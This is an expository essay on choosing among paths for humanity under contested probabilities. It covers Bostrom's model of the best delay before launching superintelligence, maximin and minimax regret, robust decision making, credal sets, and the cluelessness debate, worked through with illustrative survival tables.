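Few people would argue for launching at once if waiting made it safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r for the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

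(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and launch at once if it is already lower. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months.

A similar calculation for humanity's survival gives a very different answer. Suppose other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end them. To maximize the probability of survival, people should wait until the risk from launching has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years.

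| Time of launch | Chance that humanity survives | Life expectancy of people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 1,120 years |
| After 8 months | 81% | 1,121 years |
| After 11 years | 93% | 1,006 years |
| After 29 years | 96% | 692 years |

About half of the people now alive would have died before a launch in 29 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also compares the risk of launching with the risk of waiting, and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder warns that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks.

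The 11-year row comes from a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who asked how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and humanity's chance of survival would be 12 percentage points higher than with the eight-month delay. Even a little concern for future generations therefore makes the best launch date much later.

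The delay also depends on other assumptions. In the same example, it rises to 2.6 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, they should launch immediately. If they also value extra years less the longer they live, the delay is 1.1 years. Delays are shorter when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when its speed is in between. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 31 years, though his table misprints this as 14.

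He also considers a more detailed model in which safety research speeds up once people have a working system to study. In that model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

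### Objections to the timing argument

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but disagree with the choice of what to count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers people's wellbeing but largely ignores their preferences, such as wanting humanity to continue. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of death for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery, which normally requires the patient's consent. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

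In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of what matters, but thinks it may be part of a better one. He discusses people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, but notes that people also care about their parents, which favours speed. This answers only part of the objection, because someone can also care about descendants who have not been born.

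Other readers pointed out that failure might be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to enslave everyone else, and that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that medical progress would be a reason to wait longer. In his simplest model, if ordinary medicine reduced the death rate to 1/1,400 a year, the acceptable risk would fall to zero, and people should wait as long as safety kept improving.

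Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could more generally be the expected share of people who die. One reader also objected to this, imagining a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom answered that his simple model covers only the effect on life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing a risky technology. Average life expectancy is 42 years in the reader's example, slightly more than without superintelligence, and it is the same for a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. But humanity would survive the reader's launch and would have only a 3% chance of surviving the other.

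## Choosing a path without agreed probabilities

People who cannot agree on any path's survival probability may still agree on which path is safer. Suppose a new technology could protect humanity from other dangers but might itself cause an existential catastrophe. Governments can develop it quickly (path A), ban it (B) or develop it slowly under inspection (C). Nobody knows how hard the technology is to control, so analysts estimate each path's survival probability in three scenarios.

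| Path | Easy to control | Hard to control | Very hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop quickly | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| B: ban | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| C: develop slowly | 90% | 80% | 55% |

Now suppose that slow development without inspections would give survival probabilities of 85%, 75% and 50% in the three scenarios. Depending on how likely each scenario is, overall survival could be anywhere from 55% to 90% with inspections and from 50% to 85% without them. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the plans can still be ranked, because inspections add five percentage points in every scenario and so add five points overall, however likely each scenario is. Decision theorists say that the inspected plan "dominates" the other.

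This argument fails if the choice affects which scenario comes about. Inspections might reassure other countries so much that they build versions that are harder to control. If the third scenario has a 40% chance with inspections and a 10% chance without them, and the other two scenarios split the remaining probability equally, the chance of survival is 73% with inspections and 77% without. The inspected plan is then less safe overall, even though it is safer in every scenario.

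### Worst cases and regrets

None of A, B and C dominates another, so choosing between them requires another rule. Under maximin, people choose the path with the best worst case, which is B at 70%. Only the worst case counts under this rule. If B gave only 56% in all three scenarios, someone following maximin would still prefer it to C, even though C's survival probability would be 34 points higher in the first scenario, 24 points higher in the second and only one point lower in the third.

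Bostrom raises a more basic objection to applying maximin to final outcomes. Extinction is possible whatever people do, so every action has the same worst outcome. The best action would then be the one that brings the most benefit before an impending extinction, which implies that everyone should start partying. Comparing survival probabilities, as above or under maxipok, avoids this result. But if there is even one scenario in which everybody dies on every path, maximin still can't distinguish between the paths.

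A second rule, minimax regret, is to choose the path whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. A path's regret in a scenario is the amount by which it falls short of the best path in that scenario.

| Path | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if very hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 40 points | 40 points |
| B | 20 points | 15 points | 0 | 20 points |
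| C | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | 15 points |

This rule favours C, and a scenario in which everybody dies whichever path is taken makes no difference, because no path has any regret there. But the result can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose someone proposes destroying every advanced laboratory in the world, which would give survival probabilities of 20%, 20% and 80%. The best result in the third scenario is now 80%, so C's largest regret rises to 25 points while B's stays at 20, and the rule now favours B.

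Lempert and colleagues list other faults of the regret rule, which were known to L. J. Savage, the statistician who described it. In a group, one person's fear can count for as much as everyone else's confidence, and people can manipulate the result by misreporting their beliefs. A very unlikely disaster can also determine the choice.

Equal weights on the three scenarios also favour C, with an average of 75%, compared with 73.3% for B and 71.7% for A. Instead of assuming equal weights, we can leave the weight on the third scenario as an unknown, w, and split the rest equally between the other two. Survival is then

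A: 0.925 − 0.625w

B: 0.75 − 0.05w

C: 0.85 − 0.3w

Path A is best if w is below about 23%, path C if w is between about 23% and 40%, and path B if w is above 40%. Someone who puts w at 5% expects an 89% chance of survival on path A, and someone who puts it at 20% expects an 80% chance, but both should choose A. Two people need to argue about w only if their estimates lie on different sides of a threshold.

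The thresholds still depend on how people divide the remaining weight. If all of it goes to the first scenario, C is best from about 17% to 50%. If all of it goes to the second, C is never best, and the best choice switches from A to B at about 27%.

### Searching for a strategy that rarely fails

With three paths and three scenarios, anyone can do this on paper. Robust decision making uses a computer to do something similar for thousands of possible futures. As Lempert and colleagues describe it, analysts:

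1. list the available policies, the uncertain factors, the ways to judge success, and the possible relationships between them;
2. simulate the policies in many different futures;
3. look for a policy with low regret in most of those futures, on every measure of success;
4. search for futures in which that policy fails;
5. redesign the policy to cope with the failures, and repeat the search;
6. work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify choosing something else.

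Here, analysts use probabilities mainly at the last step, after finding out which ones could change the decision. In an ordinary decision analysis, they would ask experts for probabilities first and then calculate the best policy.

Lempert and colleagues used the method to study which policies adopted now would best combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the 21st century. They used a simple model called Wonderland, with 43 inputs, and divided the world into a rich North and a poorer South. In the model, pollution does no lasting environmental damage until it passes an unknown threshold. When people notice the damage, a later generation chooses how to respond. The researchers judged each future on four measures, covering either the North or the whole world, with or without environmental quality.

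They began with 16 fixed policies, each of which sped up the decline in pollution per unit of output by a set amount. All 16 failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. Mild policies did too little when the environment was fragile, and drastic ones wasted money when the problem would have largely gone away without them.

A mild policy called "Slight Speed-Up" did well in three futures modelled on the scenarios of the Global Scenario Group, an international team that studied sustainability, but it could fail catastrophically under slightly different assumptions about one of them. That future was "Barbarization", in which social order breaks down. Under the original assumptions, the policy steered the world away from this outcome. A planner who tested only the three published scenarios would have missed the possible failure.

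The researchers then tried adaptive policies, which adjust to events. One of these, "No Increase", required emissions to stop rising by 2010, with annual adjustments to meet the target. It did much better than the fixed policies, but a computer search found futures in which it failed. In the worst one, the target destroyed the South's economic growth for almost no benefit, because cutting pollution there cost about ten times as much as in the past and the environment could have absorbed far more pollution.

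"Safety Valve" kept the target but relaxed it whenever the cost in a region exceeded 1% of output. Across 2,278 simulated futures, it had high regret in only 51. The best alternative in those 51 was a looser target that governments enforced regardless of cost. That alternative would be better overall only if each of the 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of just under a fifth. Governments could therefore choose between the two policies without agreeing on all 43 inputs.

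This is the method's most useful result for comparing paths, but it is no guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say that the method cannot prove that one strategy is always better than another, and that their model is too crude to support actual policy. They designed the model to study sustainable development, not human survival, although sustainable development is closer to global catastrophic risk than the other uses they list, such as military procurement and higher education.

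### Who chooses the scenarios

That difference shows in the futures they kept. They generated 5,000 and discarded more than half because the population in 2050 looked implausible. They kept a future only if it had at least 700 million people in the North and seven billion in the South in that year. This filter is reasonable for a study of development, but it removes every future in which most of humanity dies before 2050, and a study of survival would have to keep those.

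Equal weights make the answer depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities, as counting paths does. If an analyst splits "very hard to control" into two versions with the same survival figures and weights all four scenarios equally, B becomes the best path. Splitting each of the other two scenarios in two instead makes A the best. Maximin and minimax regret don't have this problem, because repeating a scenario changes neither the worst case nor the largest regret.

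But a single new scenario can change the choice under both rules. Suppose everyone has overlooked the possibility that the authority enforcing the ban becomes a permanent tyranny. If the probability of survival in that scenario is 90% on path A, 20% on B and 85% on C, B's worst case goes from being the best of the three to being the worst.

Lempert and colleagues think it is safer to include some impossible futures than to leave out an important one. That makes sense while people are looking for weaknesses. But before they choose a path, someone has to judge whether a damaging future is likely enough to matter. Otherwise, an impossible future could determine the decision.

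To find futures they had missed, the researchers asked RAND experts to suggest surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. The experts proposed a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares nothing for what earlier people valued. Allowing for the breakthrough cut the required odds from nearly ten to about five, so the futures in which Safety Valve fails would need a combined probability of only about 12% to change the decision. The researchers admit that with more time, the experts might have thought of something worse. The exercise also can't rule out surprises that nobody is able to imagine.

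### Beliefs with more than one probability

Some philosophers think that people with poor evidence shouldn't settle on a single value of w. Such people can instead represent their beliefs with a credal set, a set of probability functions that are all compatible with what they know. In the example, someone's credal set might include a function for every value of w from 15% to 45%.

One rule for such people is maximality, which *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) defends as plausible. Under this rule, they should prefer one path to another only if the first has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. They may choose any path that no other path beats in this way.

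| Values of w in the credal set | Paths they may choose |
|---|---|
| 25% to 35% | C |
| 25% to 45% | B or C |
| 15% to 45% | A, B or C |

People may be free to choose either A or B even if the two aren't equally good. If they were equally good, raising A's survival probability by one percentage point in every scenario would make A better. But B would still have the higher survival probability for any w above about 32%, so someone whose set of values for w runs from 15% to 45% would still have no preference. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

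Mogensen acknowledges that maximality can permit a path that is not best on any probability function. This happens in the example when all the remaining weight goes to the second scenario. C is then worse than at least one of A and B at every w from 15% to 45%, but neither beats it across the whole range, so maximality still permits choosing it.

Problems also arise when people make several choices in a row. Mogensen describes two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. The first pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose credences in the claim run from below 40% to above 60% may refuse the first bet and then refuse the second. Similarly, two generations could each make a permissible choice and together give up a guaranteed gain in safety.

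A stricter rule is to compare options by their lowest expected value over the credal set. This avoids the problem with the two bets if people plan ahead, but Mogensen objects that it requires them to act as if the worst estimate were always correct. In the example with w between 15% and 45%, the rule favours B.

### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects. The "simple" kind arises because even a trivial act may change who is born centuries later. Mogensen's example is the story that a boy named Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning. We usually have no reason to expect such distant effects of a rescue to be good rather than bad, so Greaves thinks we can treat the two as equally likely.

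In the "complex" kind, we have reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them. Mogensen's example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives might increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might produce more inventions but put more strain on the environment. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and because so many people could live in the future, even a tiny change could outweigh the lives saved today.

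Mogensen concludes that under maximality, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer this charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. He admits he cannot prove that our credences should be so spread out, and relies partly on intuition.

Mogensen's argument is strongest for actions whose direct effect on survival is tiny. The inspections in the earlier example add five percentage points to the probability of survival, so unforeseen effects would have to lower it by at least that much to cancel the benefit. Most choices between whole paths for humanity would have large direct effects if they worked. But Mogensen also doubts there is good evidence that projects meant to reduce extinction risk work, and a credal set for their effects could include harm as well as benefit.

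### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we have not thought of many of the possible futures and can describe the others only roughly. Assigning probabilities to a list of scenarios addresses neither problem. DiGiovanni therefore represents the value of a strategy with an interval that covers all the plausible ways of filling in the details.

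*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the argument in three steps. First, to prefer an action on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that we would judge it better if we could weigh all its consequences. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of those consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. It follows that concern for the total good never gives us a reason to prefer one action to another, although other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

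The argument applies whether we are unsure how good a future would be or unsure whether our actions make it more likely. Comparing paths only by their survival probabilities avoids the first problem but leaves open whether survival would be good. The second problem remains, because a safety measure could increase the danger in a way nobody has considered.

One reply is that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out on average. *Axiological Cluelessness (2025)* applies similar reasoning to the far future. If we know nothing about whether that future will be good or bad, we should treat both as equally likely, so its expected value is zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth roughly the lives of the people extinction would kill, and certain health charities could do more good for the same money. DiGiovanni rejects exact cancellation because learning of one new possibility should change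 our views about the others and break the symmetry. So of two people who both claim complete ignorance, one can value the far future at zero on average while the other refuses to give it a value.

Another reply is that our best guesses are probably slightly better than chance, and that this is enough to choose by. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that our guesses beat chance for consequences this large. People who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, and may well discover more.

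This is a good reason for low confidence, but it does not show that our guesses are worthless. We also make everyday decisions without knowing all their consequences. DiGiovanni thinks everyday decisions are different because we understand the mechanisms better and have seen our judgements succeed. By that standard, some comparisons between paths should be more reliable than others. We have much better evidence that deflecting a large asteroid would help humanity survive this century than that speeding up economic growth would.

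The dispute continues. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional one (*Announcing*, 2026).

### The Bayesian reply

The orthodox response is to estimate the probabilities as well as possible and choose the option with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and says it may be correct, while Mogensen considers it naive.

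Its main advantage is that it always gives an answer. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people have to use rough and contested probabilities whenever they cannot avoid a choice, because doing nothing is one of the options. Governments that refuse to estimate w will still follow some path, perhaps A if nobody restrains the developers.

DiGiovanni replies that having to choose does not give us a reason to choose one option rather than another. That is correct, but it makes less practical difference than it seems to. Under maximality, people may always choose a path that is best on some probability function in their set. Someone who finds A, B and C incomparable can therefore act on a best guess of w without breaking the rule, but they can't claim that the evidence requires everyone else to make the same choice. They can also choose on other grounds, such as whether the people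 affected have agreed to the risk.

Sometimes people can choose well without settling a disputed probability. Price discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The engineers who had warned about the seals were asking only for a delay. If waiting for warmer weather had little downside, it was the better choice whichever figure was right.

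### Keeping options open

People who choose a path may also be able to change course later. In the main example, governments might begin with slow development and switch to a ban if they see signs that the technology is very hard to control. Suppose that in the third scenario they have a two in three chance of seeing such signs in time, and that switching then raises their chance of survival from 55% to 70%. Their overall chance of survival in that scenario is then 65%. False alarms and monitoring lower survival by one percentage point in each of the other two scenarios, to 89% and 79%.

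This adaptive path is best for any w from about 20% to 64%, whereas C was best only from 23% to 40%. Its largest regret is 11 points, compared with 15 for C. People with a much wider range of beliefs about how dangerous the technology is can now agree on what to do first.

The benefit of the adaptive path depends on seeing the warning in time. If the chance of that is below 10%, the adaptive path is not the best choice for any value of w. Against a catastrophe that strikes without warning, planning to change course later is slightly worse than the original plan.

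Waiting has its own risks. One reader points out in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* that saving resources until we know more may attract powerful groups that want to seize them. Lempert and colleagues add that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice, and that new information can make people less certain.

Keeping every option open may not be desirable. Democratic constitutions rule out some choices, such as ignoring the result of an election, so that later voters can correct mistakes. A similar rule for humanity would protect its ability to change course by forbidding steps that would permanently remove that ability.

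How well an option works also depends on the people who will use it. In the worst future the search found for Safety Valve, later leaders in the South gave no weight to human health and let pollution keep rising while repeated epidemics killed much of their population. A fixed limit set decades earlier was also very costly in that future, but it did much less harm because it kept pollution below the level at which those leaders would have had to decide whether to curb it.
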